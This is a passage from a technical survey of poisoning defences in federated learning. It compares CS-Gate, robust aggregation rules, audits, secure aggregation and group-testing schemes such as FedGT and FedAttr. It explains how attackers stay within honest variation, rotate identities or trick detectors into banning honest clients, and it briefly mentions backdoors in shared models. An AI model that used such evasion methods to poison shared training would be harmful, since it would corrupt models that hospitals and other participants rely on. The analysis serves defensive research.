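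The first import helps, the second overshoots, and the third leaves the receiver worse off than if it had imported nothing. Yet the benefit measured against the fixed reference is still 0.469. For $w = 1$ and $\kappa = \tfrac12$, this happens with any source between 2 and 4.

The example leaves out local training between imports, which would limit the damage. If local training halved the model's distance from 0 before each import, the model would settle at 1.67 with a loss of 0.22, better than the local 0.5. Each import would still make the model worse. Xu and Leung present both results as examples and leave open whether a rule that tracks both references could avoid the two problems.

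### Results against both oracles

Xu and Leung ran CS-Gate with each reference on the same 20 random seeds and scored every run against both oracles. The sites used logistic regression. "Ever wrong" is the share of triples that received a definite verdict of the wrong sign at least once in 600 rounds.

| Oracle | Measure | Sites using fixed reference | Sites using current reference |
|---|---|---|---|
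| Fixed | Useful transfers admitted | 77% | 36% |
| Fixed | Harmful transfers admitted | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Fixed | Ever wrong | 7% | 20% |
| Current | Useful transfers admitted | 61% | 55% |
| Current | Harmful transfers admitted | 29% | 2% |
| Current | Ever wrong | 39% | 24% |

Sites that used the fixed reference correctly identified most transfers that would have helped their original model. But they admitted 29% of the transfers that harmed their current model, compared with 2% for sites that used the current reference. Final accuracy depends on the current model, and the Canadian minority sites did slightly worse with the fixed reference, by 0.030 in log loss (95% interval 0.007 to 0.051).

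The table doesn't give a false rejection rate. A useful transfer that a site didn't admit may have been rejected or still undecided, and the "ever wrong" rows combine false rejections with false admissions. Undecided cases were common. Sites with the fixed reference abstained on an average of 41% of triples after 150 rounds and 24% after 600. These averages cover several settings, including re-testing rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so they don't show the effect of re-testing.

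### What the confidence sequence covers

Even by the fixed oracle, sites that used the fixed reference made a wrong verdict on 7% of triples, or about 65 per run. If CS-Gate's intervals covered the oracle's benefit, at most one run in 20 should contain any wrong verdict. The intervals cover a different quantity,

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le t} \lambda_i\,\mu_i}{\sum_{i\le t}\lambda_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected value of observation $i$ given everything before it, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that the receiver sets from earlier observations. This is a weighted average over all rounds so far. The oracle averages over patients with equal weights and looks only at the current round. The two can have opposite signs, so the 5% guarantee doesn't carry over to the oracle.

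Suppose a source's benefit is 0.2 for the first 100 rounds and −0.1 from then on. If all rounds are weighted equally, the average benefit stays positive until round 300. For those last 200 rounds, the receiver can have a valid interval for the average that lies above zero and still admit a harmful source. The receiver would be similarly slow to stop rejecting a source that was harmful at first and later became useful.

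Using a different confidence sequence would solve only part of the problem. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) state in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* that the sequence CS-Gate uses, by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, was designed for a constant mean. The sequence by Howard and colleagues and the one Chugg and Ramdas propose both cover the unweighted average of a changing mean. Either would remove the unequal weights, but old rounds would still count as much as recent ones.

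The receiver could discard old observations, but this would widen its intervals. At CS-Gate's error level, the half-width after $n$ observations is always more than $21/n$ on the scale from −1 to 1, so a receiver typically needs more than 2,100 observations to establish a benefit of 0.01. Xu and Leung also tested a simplified version of an earlier method, Fed-TAPS, that starts over in every round. It admitted no transfers, harmful or useful, so every site ended with its local model.

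### Language models

The current reference did much less well when the sites trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that read the patients' records as text. Checking all 936 triples would have been too expensive, so Xu and Leung followed 60, chosen to include clear and borderline cases, over five seeds. At round 100, the shares of harmful transfers admitted were:

| Oracle | Sites using fixed reference | Sites using current reference |
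|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18% | 43% |
| Current | 60% | 43% |

Testing with the current reference still admitted fewer transfers that harmed the current model, but the figure was 43%, far above the 2% with logistic regression. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 60 triples aren't a random sample. One likely cause of the higher percentage is that an average over past rounds can't quickly follow changes in the benefits. Over 500 rounds, every triple's benefit, measured with the current reference, changed sign at least once.

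In the 500-round runs, Xu and Leung scored each reference only against its own oracle. At the end, sites with the fixed reference admitted 96% of useful transfers and 15% of harmful ones, while sites with the current reference admitted 59% and 55%. The fixed reference scored better partly because its target is easier to track.

### Five attackers among thirteen sites

In the strongest attack, five majority sites (38% of all sites) reversed their local updates and doubled them. If all honest updates were 1, the plain average would be $(8 - 10)/13 \approx -0.15$, so the model would move away from the solution in every round. The table shows the reduction in log loss compared with local training after 600 rounds, averaged over 20 seeds. Negative numbers mean a site would have done better on its own.

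| Method | Canadian minority, no attack | Canadian minority, five attackers | Worst honest group, five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.568 | −4,812 | −6,057 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.660 | −14.1 | −22.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.570 | −6.09 | −11.1 |
| Krum | 0.527 | −1.81 | −2.74 |
| FLTrust | 0.574 | 0.545 | −0.009 |
| FedFomo | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.023 |
| CS-Gate | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.020 |
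| Single-round Fed-TAPS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 14 methods in this comparison, only FedFomo and CS-Gate improved on local training for every honest group. The margin over FLTrust is small, about 0.03 for the worst-off group, and FLTrust had the advantage of 100 clean records from honest majority sites. The median and the trimmed mean failed even though the five attackers were a minority. The bound given earlier makes this less surprising, since any rule that tolerates five attackers among 13 clients can have a squared error of at least 5/3 times the variance among honest clients.

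FedFomo and CS-Gate both let each receiver test models on its own data. In FedFomo, a client uses its own validation data to compare the loss of each peer's model with that of its own previous model. It gives no weight to models that do worse and weights the others by their improvement divided by their distance from its previous model. A reversed update usually produces a worse model and so gets no weight.

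FedFomo provides this protection but also rejects most useful transfers. Xu and Leung counted any positive weight as admission and found that, without an attack, FedFomo admitted 18% of the transfers that were useful by the current oracle and 8% of those that were harmful. FLTrust admitted 29% of each. CS-Gate with the current reference admitted 55% of useful transfers and 2% of harmful ones without an attack, and 45% and 3% under attack. These results come from one simulated federation and one crude kind of attack, so they are weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the gate.

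### An audit before deployment

Because neither reference guarantees a good final model, Xu and Leung add a test after training ends. Each site compares its final federated model with its local model on audit patients that the gate never used. The site deploys the federated model only if the lower confidence limit for its benefit over the local model is above zero, and otherwise uses the local model.

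Suppose there are $M$ final models with $m$ audit observations each. Let $\bar B_q$ be the average observed benefit of model $q$ and $\mu_q$ its true benefit on the audit population. With probability at least $1 - \eta$, every model satisfies

$$\lvert \bar B_q - \mu_q\rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2M}{\eta}} .$$

The bound holds whatever happened during training because, once the models are frozen, the audit observations no longer influence them. An ordinary Hoeffding-type bound therefore applies to each model, and Bonferroni's correction extends it to all $M$ models. For 13 models and $\eta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.16 with 500 observations, 0.05 with 5,000 and 0.025 with 20,000.

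If the audit observations are independent, the sites can use a bound by Maurer and Pontil that is narrower when the observed benefits vary little. Its limiting width is still about 5% greater here than that of an interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. With the Maurer-Pontil bound, the audit of the logistic models gave these results:

| Observations per model | Deployed, fixed reference | Deployed, current reference | Sites worse than local on test data, fixed | Sites worse than local on test data, current |
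|---|---|---|---|---|
| no audit | all | all | 37 of 260 | 24 of 260 |
| 500 | almost none | almost none | not reported | not reported |
| 5,000 | 65% | 72% | 12 of 260 | 12 of 260 |
| 20,000 | 92% | 95% | 30 of 260 | 20 of 260 |

No deployed model had a negative benefit on the audit population. The last two columns use a separate test set, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Their values rise again with 20,000 observations because the audit then approves many majority sites whose gains are close to zero. With 5,000 observations, the sites kept 98% of the average gain despite using their local models in about a third of cases. Most of those cases were at majority sites, which had little to gain from the federation.

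The audit also looks for stale imports, which a site still admits although they now harm its final model. Across the 20 seeds, sites with the fixed reference admitted 7,958 imports at the end, of which 1,851 were harmful. With 5,000 observations, the audit found 197 of these using the Hoeffding bound and 691 using Maurer and Pontil's bound. With 20,000 observations, it found 1,513 using Maurer and Pontil's bound, including 353 of the 355 that raised the log loss by at least 0.01. It never reported a helpful import as harmful. The audit re-tests only imports that a site still admits, so it can't identify a source that the site wrongly rejected.

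With the language models, using 5,000 observations reduced the number of sites that did worse than local training from 19 of 65 to 6 with the fixed reference, and from 15 to 3 with the current one. Falling back on local models also raised the average gain from 0.68 to 0.75 with the fixed reference, and from 0.85 to 0.94 with the current one.

Real hospitals may not have enough data for such an audit. The benchmark has 974 U.S. patients at three sites and reserves an eighth of each site's patients for the audit, or about 40 per site if the sites are the same size. Xu and Leung could draw thousands of observations from so few patients because their formula generates a new outcome for each draw. A real patient has only one outcome, so 40 patients would give only 40 observations. The Hoeffding margin would then be 0.56, and a site would almost always fall back on its local model.

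## Attacks that stay within the normal range

Attackers who know that the server looks for unusual updates can keep their own within the variation of honest clients, as published attacks have done. No threshold applied to a single round then reliably separates the two groups. The server can still limit the damage, because a small shift usually has to last many rounds to do much harm, and it leaves evidence across those rounds.

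### How far undetected clients can move the average

Suppose all honest clients' data come from one distribution, so their updates along any given direction vary around the same mean. Suppose also that this variation has standard deviation 1 and is independent across clients and rounds. If 10 of 100 clients each add a shift of 3, the average moves by 0.3. The standard error of an average of 100 honest updates is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the shift in the average is three times the standard error. In any one round, a three-sigma limit on individual updates catches only about half of the 10 attackers.

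A running total quickly exposes a client that shifts its updates by 3 standard deviations every round. Its expected standardised total after $T$ rounds is $3\sqrt T$, which passes 5 in the third round. With a limit of 5, the probability that any of 100 honest clients reaches the limit within 500 rounds is at most 1.4%. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 100 rounds to reach the limit, but it moves the average by only 0.05 per round, half the sampling error.

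More generally, let $b$ of $n$ clients be malicious and let $c$ be the limit on the total. A shift of $c/\sqrt T$ has an expected total of exactly $c$ after $T$ rounds. Over those rounds it moves the average by

$$T \cdot \frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt T} = \frac{bc\sqrt T}{n},$$

while the honest noise in the average adds up to about $\sqrt{T/n}$. The ratio of the two is $bc/\sqrt n$, however long the run. With $b = 10$, $n = 100$ and $c = 5$, the ratio is 5:

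| Rounds | Shift with an expected total of 5 | Average moved per round | Sum over all rounds | Honest noise, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

By the end of each row, the server has caught at least half of the attackers. Catching 95% of clients with a shift of 0.5 takes up to about 177 rounds.

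The sums overstate the damage wherever the honest clients' gradients oppose the shift. If the loss in one parameter is $\mu w^2/2$, the honest gradient is $\mu w$, and a constant shift $s$ in the average gradient moves the model only until the two cancel, at a distance of $s/\mu$ from the optimum. For $s = 0.05$, that distance is 0.05 if $\mu = 1$, but 5 if the loss is nearly flat and $\mu = 0.01$.

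The detection times, however, are optimistic because they assume that the server knows which direction to watch. If it can measure only the length of a client's summed deviations over 10,000 coordinates, a shift of 3 takes about 79 rounds to stand out as clearly, and a shift of 0.5 takes about 2,800. The calculation also fails if honest clients' data follow different distributions, because their offsets then accumulate in the same way as an attacker's.

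### Why the server needs memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server without memory can't remove this kind of bias. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the optimum by at least a constant times

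$$\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss.

Knowing which client sent each update can help the server detect an attack. Suppose that in each round about ten of 100 clients send the value 3 and the rest send 0. All the clients may be honest, each with a 10% chance of drawing a 3, so that the true mean is 0.3. Or the same ten malicious clients may be sending every 3, and the true mean is 0. If the clients' names are shuffled, the server cannot distinguish the two cases, and any estimate of the mean is off by at least 0.15 in one of them. With names, the server can distinguish them after a few rounds, because an honest client has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending three 3s in a row.

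The proof requires the number of malicious clients, $b$, to be at least $4(1 + \ln t)$ for a run of $t$ rounds, which means 29 for 500 rounds. It therefore doesn't cover ten attackers among 100, though the example suggests the problem is much the same.

A server that keeps no record of earlier rounds could narrow the range of updates it accepts in each round, but this also removes honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with no attackers and the same data distribution at all 16 clients. Half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next and so on, and each client used one image per step. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they ignored gradients from the other classes.

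Their remedy leaves the memory with the clients. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest one:

$$m_{k,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{k,t} + \beta\, m_{k,t-1}.$$

Once this average has built up, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ times that of a single gradient. A shift of half a single gradient's standard deviation therefore equals 2.2 standard deviations of the average with $\beta = 0.9$, and 7.1 with $\beta = 0.99$. Malicious clients can still send anything, but the range of honest values they have to hide in is much narrower. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule, without keeping records on individual clients or banning any of them. By contrast, SafeguardSGD permanently removes suspects, which Karimireddy and colleagues call "a decision of high risk".

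With suitable step sizes and momentum, they proved that the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n + \frac bn\right)},$$

so the permanent error disappears. The constants are less encouraging. For their own aggregation rule, centred clipping, which limits how far each client can pull the result away from the previous round's, the proof allows at most 10% malicious clients and contains a factor of 4,000. The experiments went better than that. With five of 25 clients malicious on CIFAR-10, small coordinated shifts clearly lowered accuracy under every robust rule without momentum, while centred clipping with momentum came very close to training without an attack.

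The theorem assumes that honest clients' gradients are unbiased with bounded variance, that all clients draw from the same distribution, and that the set of malicious clients never changes. Momentum is also of little use for phones that take part only once, because they have no earlier gradients to average.

### How attackers get honest clients rejected

If the server measures deviations from the round's average, attackers shift that average and make honest clients appear to deviate too. When ten of 100 clients shift by 3, the average moves by 0.3, so the malicious clients appear to deviate by 2.7 and the honest ones by −0.3. If the ten stayed in training, the honest clients' totals, divided by the square root of the number of rounds, would reach −5 after about 278 rounds.

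The malicious clients reach the limit first, after about four rounds, so a server that bans them promptly also protects the honest ones. With $b$ malicious clients out of $n$, honest clients take $((n-b)/b)^2$ times as many rounds to reach the limit. This ratio depends only on the share of malicious clients, and it falls from 81 with ten malicious clients out of 100 to 2.25 with 40.

Using a median as the reference limits how far attackers can move it. Ignoring sampling noise, ten malicious clients out of 100 can move it by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however far they shift their updates, and 40 can move it by at most 0.97. If the server adds this worst case to its tolerance for honest offsets, the limit on false rejections holds whatever the attackers do. But the server can then be sure of detecting only shifts above twice the tolerance, which is 0.28 standard deviations with ten malicious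 clients and 1.93 with 40. Byzantine SGD doubles its limit for the same reason.

Most guarantees described so far don't include such an allowance. An e-process loses its limit on false bans if the attack pushes honest clients' flag rates above the assumed value. A threshold that flags 1% of honest updates in clean runs flags 8.7% once the reference has moved by 0.97. FedRR's rank-based guarantee fails too. If one of its five clients always ranked lowest, the other four would rank higher than chance predicts, and a standard approximation suggests that the rate of false alarms about each of them would roughly double. A reference computed from the server's own clean data is safer because no update in the current round can move it, although the server computes it using the current model, which earlier attacks may have changed.

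*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the best measurements of the effect, from tests of FLDetector against an attacker that knew how it worked. The table shows the results with 20% malicious clients. Each cell gives the share of honest clients removed, then the share of malicious clients missed.

| Dataset | One gradient per round | Local training in each round |
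|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% / 100% | 1% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% / 30% | 6% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% / 33% | 17% / 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

In the first MNIST run, the server removed about 36 of 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%. FLDetector removes the group of clients whose updates are hardest to predict, and when the attackers' updates are easy to predict, that group consists of honest clients. The attack seems to have caused these removals, because the server removed no honest clients in 12 other settings that had distorted images or labels but no attack designed for the detector.

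A false rejection rate means little without the rate of missed detections. In the FEMNIST row, for example, the false rejection rate is zero because the server rejected no clients.

### New identities and short attacks

The server keeps a separate running total for each client identity, so a malicious client that returns under a new name every 25 rounds starts from zero each time. The bound in the 25-round row of the table then applies throughout training. Ten such clients can move the average by about 0.1 in every round of a 500-round run, compared with 0.022 if they kept the same names. An attacker who uses many names at once also controls a larger share of the clients.

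Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different clients can be malicious in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, which is easier for hospitals than for phones.

The server could also give newcomers no weight for their first 25 rounds. A hospital would then miss 5% of a 500-round run, but a phone that takes part only once would never contribute. Testing newcomers as a group needs no waiting period. If ten of the 20 newcomers in each round shift their updates by 0.5, the group's total reaches 5 after about 20 rounds, even if the client identities keep changing. But the test can't identify which ten shifted their updates, and excluding the whole group would reject ten honest clients.

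Screening over a long history can also miss short attacks, because the honest rounds dilute the shift. If a client behaves honestly for 99 rounds and then shifts by 4 once, its total rises by only $4/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$. Ten such clients together move the average by 0.4 in that round. Shorter windows help, but no history can reveal an attacker before its first bad update. The server therefore also needs a limit on each round, such as a cap on the length of updates, which bounds the damage without rejecting anyone. In ordinary training, honest updates gradually correct a single bad step, but one poisoned update may be enough to plant a backdoor.

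### What the 2025 evaluations found

Researchers have tested many published defences only under easy conditions. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, half gave all clients similar data, and about 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24% tested the cross-device setting, and 4% measured how well the model performed for individual clients.

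They then tested three defences again under harder conditions. With 20% of clients malicious and local training in each round, the trimmed mean lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy under attack was 80% when clients' data differed moderately and 59% when they differed greatly. Without an attack, the two accuracies were only two points apart. Overall accuracy also understated the harm. In a version of CIFAR-10 where one class had ten times as many images as each of the others, accuracy under attack was 48% overall but 27% when every class counted equally.

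In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used two training algorithms and gave clients either similar or different data, for 2,040 settings in total. The table gives average accuracy on MNIST under model poisoning when clients sent one gradient per round.

| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
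| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Averaged over both algorithms and both kinds of data, six of the 17 defences did worse on MNIST than plain averaging. FLTrust did best, but it had clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, backdoor attacks succeeded 46% of the time against FLTrust, compared with 9% against Multi-Krum.

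Attacks that stayed within the normal range were not always effective. Under ALIE, average accuracy across the defences fell from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop on CIFAR-10 to the attack's default settings, so it is weak evidence of how a better-tuned version would perform.

The benchmark reports accuracy and the success rate of backdoors but not false rejections, so a reader can't tell whether a defence failed because the server accepted malicious updates or discarded honest ones. One indirect sign of discarded honest updates is that some defences filtered so strictly when clients' data differed that training slowed down, and Zhang and colleagues had to lower the learning rate. Khan and colleagues report false rejections, but only for FLDetector. They also simulated both kinds of error in FedRecover, a method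 for repairing a model after an attack. When the server removed 30% of honest clients and missed 30% of malicious ones, accuracy recovered to 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. Because both errors rose together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing honest clients.

These evaluations confirm an earlier warning in *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) that the robustness of existing defences "may be overrated". That conclusion came from about 1,500 trials of six aggregation rules against six attacks.

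### How many clients an attacker controls

Nearly all these results assume the attacker controls a large share of the clients, usually about a fifth. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares unrealistic for phones. If only one of 1,000 phones in a round is malicious and shifts its update by 3, the average moves by 0.003, a tenth of the sampling error from honest updates.

Rejecting updates is also inefficient when so few clients are malicious. A test that wrongly rejects 1% of honest updates discards about ten of them to catch the one malicious phone, so at least 90% of its rejections are false. Capping the length of updates reduces accuracy much less. In attack-free training on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy both with and without the cap, compared with 46.9% for Krum.

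Khan and colleagues found further support in a much larger dataset of questions and answers from about 342,000 Stack Overflow users. They trained for 1,500 rounds with 50 users per round. An attack that did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% were malicious.

Small shifts can still add up. If a different malicious phone shifts the average by 0.003 in each of 1,000 rounds, the shifts sum to 3, while the noise from honest phones sums to about 1. Tracking individual phones would not detect this, because each malicious phone appears only once. Whether the total shift matters depends on how strongly honest updates counteract it.

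The argument that attackers control only a small share of clients does not apply to a consortium of ten hospitals, where a single compromised member is 10% of the clients. The server can at least track each hospital's updates over hundreds of rounds, but it still has to distinguish shifts caused by an attacker from those caused by unusual patients.

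## Testing when individual updates are hidden

To track a hospital over hundreds of rounds, the server has to see its updates, which can reveal a good deal about its patients. In one of Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, an attacker who read the sites' updates estimated each site's mix of traffic classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the estimated and true mixes. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the individual updates that most screening tests need.

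### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 want to send the updates 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 5 for clients 1 and 2, −2 for clients 1 and 3, and 7 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Sum of its masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
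| 1 | 0.10 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2 − 7 = −5 | −4.92 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The server learns the total and therefore the average, 0.10. Real protocols use masks from a large range of integers and let the sums wrap around, so a masked number on its own carries no information. If client 3's update is −3.22 instead, the server receives −8.22 from that client and the total becomes −3.00. This total indicates that something is wrong, but any of the three clients could be responsible.

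The server can't simply discard an update either, because pairwise masks cancel only across the full set of participants (*Poison to Detect*, 2025). Without client 3's number, the other two add up to 5.22 instead of 0.22. When a client loses its connection, the others can reveal shares that let the server reconstruct the missing masks. A dishonest server could misuse these shares to unmask a client that is still connected, so in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), clients stop the protocol if any client appears as both active and dropped.

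Tests that need only the average model, such as Bonnerjee and colleagues' test for a change during training, still work when individual updates are hidden. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) describes two robust rules that others have adapted to this setting. One approximates the geometric median from several secure sums per round. The other gives the server the distances between clients' updates so that it can run Multi-Krum, though it is unclear how much those distances reveal.

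### Overlapping groups in FedGT

Xhemrishi and colleagues' own method uses group testing, which finds a few infected people among many by testing pooled samples. It has four steps:

1. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups.
2. Each group runs secure aggregation separately, so the server receives one sum per group.
3. The server tests each sum for signs of a malicious member.
4. From the pattern of results, the server works out which clients are suspect and removes them. Training continues with secure aggregation over the rest.

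Here is a small assignment of six clients to four groups:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Suppose the tests make no mistakes. If D is the only attacker, groups 2 and 3 test positive, and the two negative groups clear every other client. If A and B are the attackers, groups 1, 2 and 3 test positive, and group 4 clears C, E and F. D is honest but remains a suspect because both of its groups contain an attacker. If A and F are the attackers, all four groups test positive and all six clients are suspects.

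Real tests do make mistakes, so the server calculates each client's log odds of being honest given the list of results $r$:

$$\ell_k = \ln\frac{P(k \text{ honest} \mid r)}{P(k \text{ malicious} \mid r)} .$$

The calculation assumes that each group result has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the threshold version of FedGT, the server flags every client whose log odds fall below a limit. In the count version, it estimates the number of attackers from the number of negative groups and flags that many clients.

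To test each group, the server measures the group model's accuracy on 100 examples that the server holds and summarises the model's final layer in one number. It then clusters the groups on these two values, treats the most accurate cluster as clean and declares all other groups positive.

### Errors and lost privacy

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, up to five clients trained on wrong labels, and the server ran the group test once. Xhemrishi and colleagues do not report missed detections and false alarms separately. They divide both counts by 15 and average the results, so multiplying by 30 gives the average number of clients that the server misclassified:

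| Data | Attack | Count version | Threshold version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one class relabelled | 2.4 of 15 | 3.2 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | one class relabelled | 2.6 of 15 | 4.1 of 15 |
| Skin images | one class relabelled | 2.6 of 15 | 5.9 of 15 |
| MNIST | all labels shifted | 2.1 of 15 | 2.6 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | all labels shifted | 2.1 of 15 | 3.1 of 15 |
| Skin images | all labels shifted | 1.8 of 15 | 3.5 of 15 |

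The figure of 5.9 implies many false rejections. The runs averaged at most three attackers, so even if the server had missed all of them, it would still have flagged about three of 12 honest clients. Errors also grow with the number of attackers. The preprint, *FedGT* (2023), calculates the same measure for the threshold version with a 5% error rate per group test. The result is no misclassified clients with one attacker, about two with three, and four or five with five.

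The skin images came from different imaging devices, so honest clients had different data. In the preprint's single run without an attack, the threshold version lowered the share of melanomas classified as harmless moles from 25.9% to 15.9%, but it also lowered accuracy averaged over all classes from 63.3% to 60.7%. Since nobody attacked, the server had probably removed honest clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues argue that such removals can help, because some honest clients harm the model. But with five attackers, the threshold version's accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 60.3% without any defence and 61.4% for the count version.

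FedGT gives up some privacy because the server sees sums of four updates instead of 15. With groups of one, there would be no privacy left. Overlap can reveal more than the group size suggests. If the letters stand for updates in the six-client example, the server can combine the four sums into

$$(A+B+C) - (A+D+E) + (B+D+F) - (C+E+F) = 2(B - E).$$

Although every group has three members, the server learns the exact difference between two clients' updates by combining group sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT is as private as secure aggregation with $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any such combination, which is 2 in this example. They chose their own groups so that $r$ is 4 for 15 clients, and 6 for 30 clients in 12 groups of six.

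Their designs allow for up to five attackers among 15 clients or eight among 30. Within those limits, the chance that every group contains an attacker is at most 20%. Each additional group roughly doubles the computation needed for the exact calculation, so the method suits training across a few hospitals better than training across many phones.

### New groups in every round

One false group alarm can implicate several honest clients. If A is the only attacker, groups 1 and 2 correctly test positive. If group 3 also tests positive by mistake, both of B's groups and both of D's groups are positive.

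Suppose the server flags a client whenever both of its groups test positive. Suppose also that a group with an attacker always tests positive, and that a clean group does so 5% of the time, independently of the others. With random assignments, an honest client's chance of being flagged in a round is 0.25% with no attackers, 4% with one and 43% with two. Even with no attackers, an honest client has a 71% chance of being flagged at least once in 500 independent rounds.

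Repeating the test with the same groups doesn't clear D when A and B are malicious, since both of D's groups test positive every time. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) reports experiments in which reusing the same groups brought no improvement, so it uses a different preset grouping in each round and combines the results. It also adapts Quality Inference, which compares groups and adjusts each member's score according to how well its group did.

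Their measure is the F1 score, $2C/(2C+F+M)$, where $C$ is the number of attackers caught, $F$ the number of honest clients flagged and $M$ the number of attackers missed. With five attackers among 15 clients and 20 rounds, the average scores were:

| Data | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, all rounds | Quality Inference, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
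| CIFAR-10, different clients | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Skin images | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

New groups helped greatly when clients had similar data. When clients had different data on CIFAR-10, FedGT scored 0.50, no better than flagging all 15 clients, which also gives $10/(10+10) = 0.5$. The paper doesn't report a separate false alarm rate or any detection results without attackers.

Random regrouping could in principle support a valid sequential test. In the six-client example with at most two attackers, an honest client has at most a 43% chance of being flagged in each round, regardless of earlier results. Using an e-process designed for malicious clients that are flagged 90% of the time, the server would ban such a client after about ten rounds and keep the chance of banning any honest client at or below 5%. The calculation fails if an honest hospital's unusual data make its groups test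 positive.

Each new assignment also gives the server new equations. Eight sums cannot determine 15 updates, but two rounds with different groups provide 16 sums. Near convergence, a client's model hardly changes between rounds, so the server might be able to approximately solve for every client's update. *Detect & Score* acknowledges this risk and leaves open how to choose groups that preserve privacy over many rounds.

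### Estimating one client by subtraction

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) estimates individual updates directly to find clients that trained a language model on watermarked text in breach of a licence. For each client, the server requests sums of updates from five random groups that include the client and five that don't. It then subtracts one average from the other, which cancels the other clients' updates on average.

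The owner of the text turns each estimate into a score $z_t$ and flags the client if $Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_t z_t$ exceeds 4. In tests with ten clients, three of them using watermarked text, the method had flagged all three and only those three after five rounds in each of the three runs per setting. When the clients' data differed extremely, however, it flagged 11% of the innocent clients.

The error bound is much weaker than these results. If an innocent client's scores average at most $\epsilon$ and vary around that average with a spread parameter $\nu$, the probability of a false flag after $T$ rounds is at most

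$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(4 - \epsilon\sqrt T)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \epsilon\sqrt T < 4 .$$

With the paper's measured values of $\epsilon = 1.2$ and $\nu = 0.85$, the bound is 30% after five rounds. It no longer applies from round 12 onwards, because a lasting offset of 1.2 would by itself push the total above the threshold of 4. The threshold would have to rise with $\sqrt T$, and even then the bound would cover only one decision at a planned time, not a check after every round.

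The privacy bound is also incomplete. It limits what one client's estimate reveals, but the server receives 100 sums per round for ten clients. A curious server could almost certainly solve these sums as a system of equations and recover every update exactly.

### Proving that a hidden update passes a check

Clients can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show the server that their hidden updates satisfy a fixed condition, such as a maximum length, without revealing anything else about the updates. *RoFL* (2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation and shows that a length limit stops a single client from replacing the whole model, although other attacks remain possible.

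An invalid update should not force honest clients to abandon the round. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) criticise earlier systems, including RoFL, that have to abort when they detect disruption. In their system, *Armadillo*, the server still obtains a valid sum, and malicious clients can influence it only by choosing values within the permitted range. In *EIFFeL* (2021), clients check one another's proofs. Removing a client outright requires more accusations than the number of attackers the protocol tolerates, so attackers can't do it on their own.

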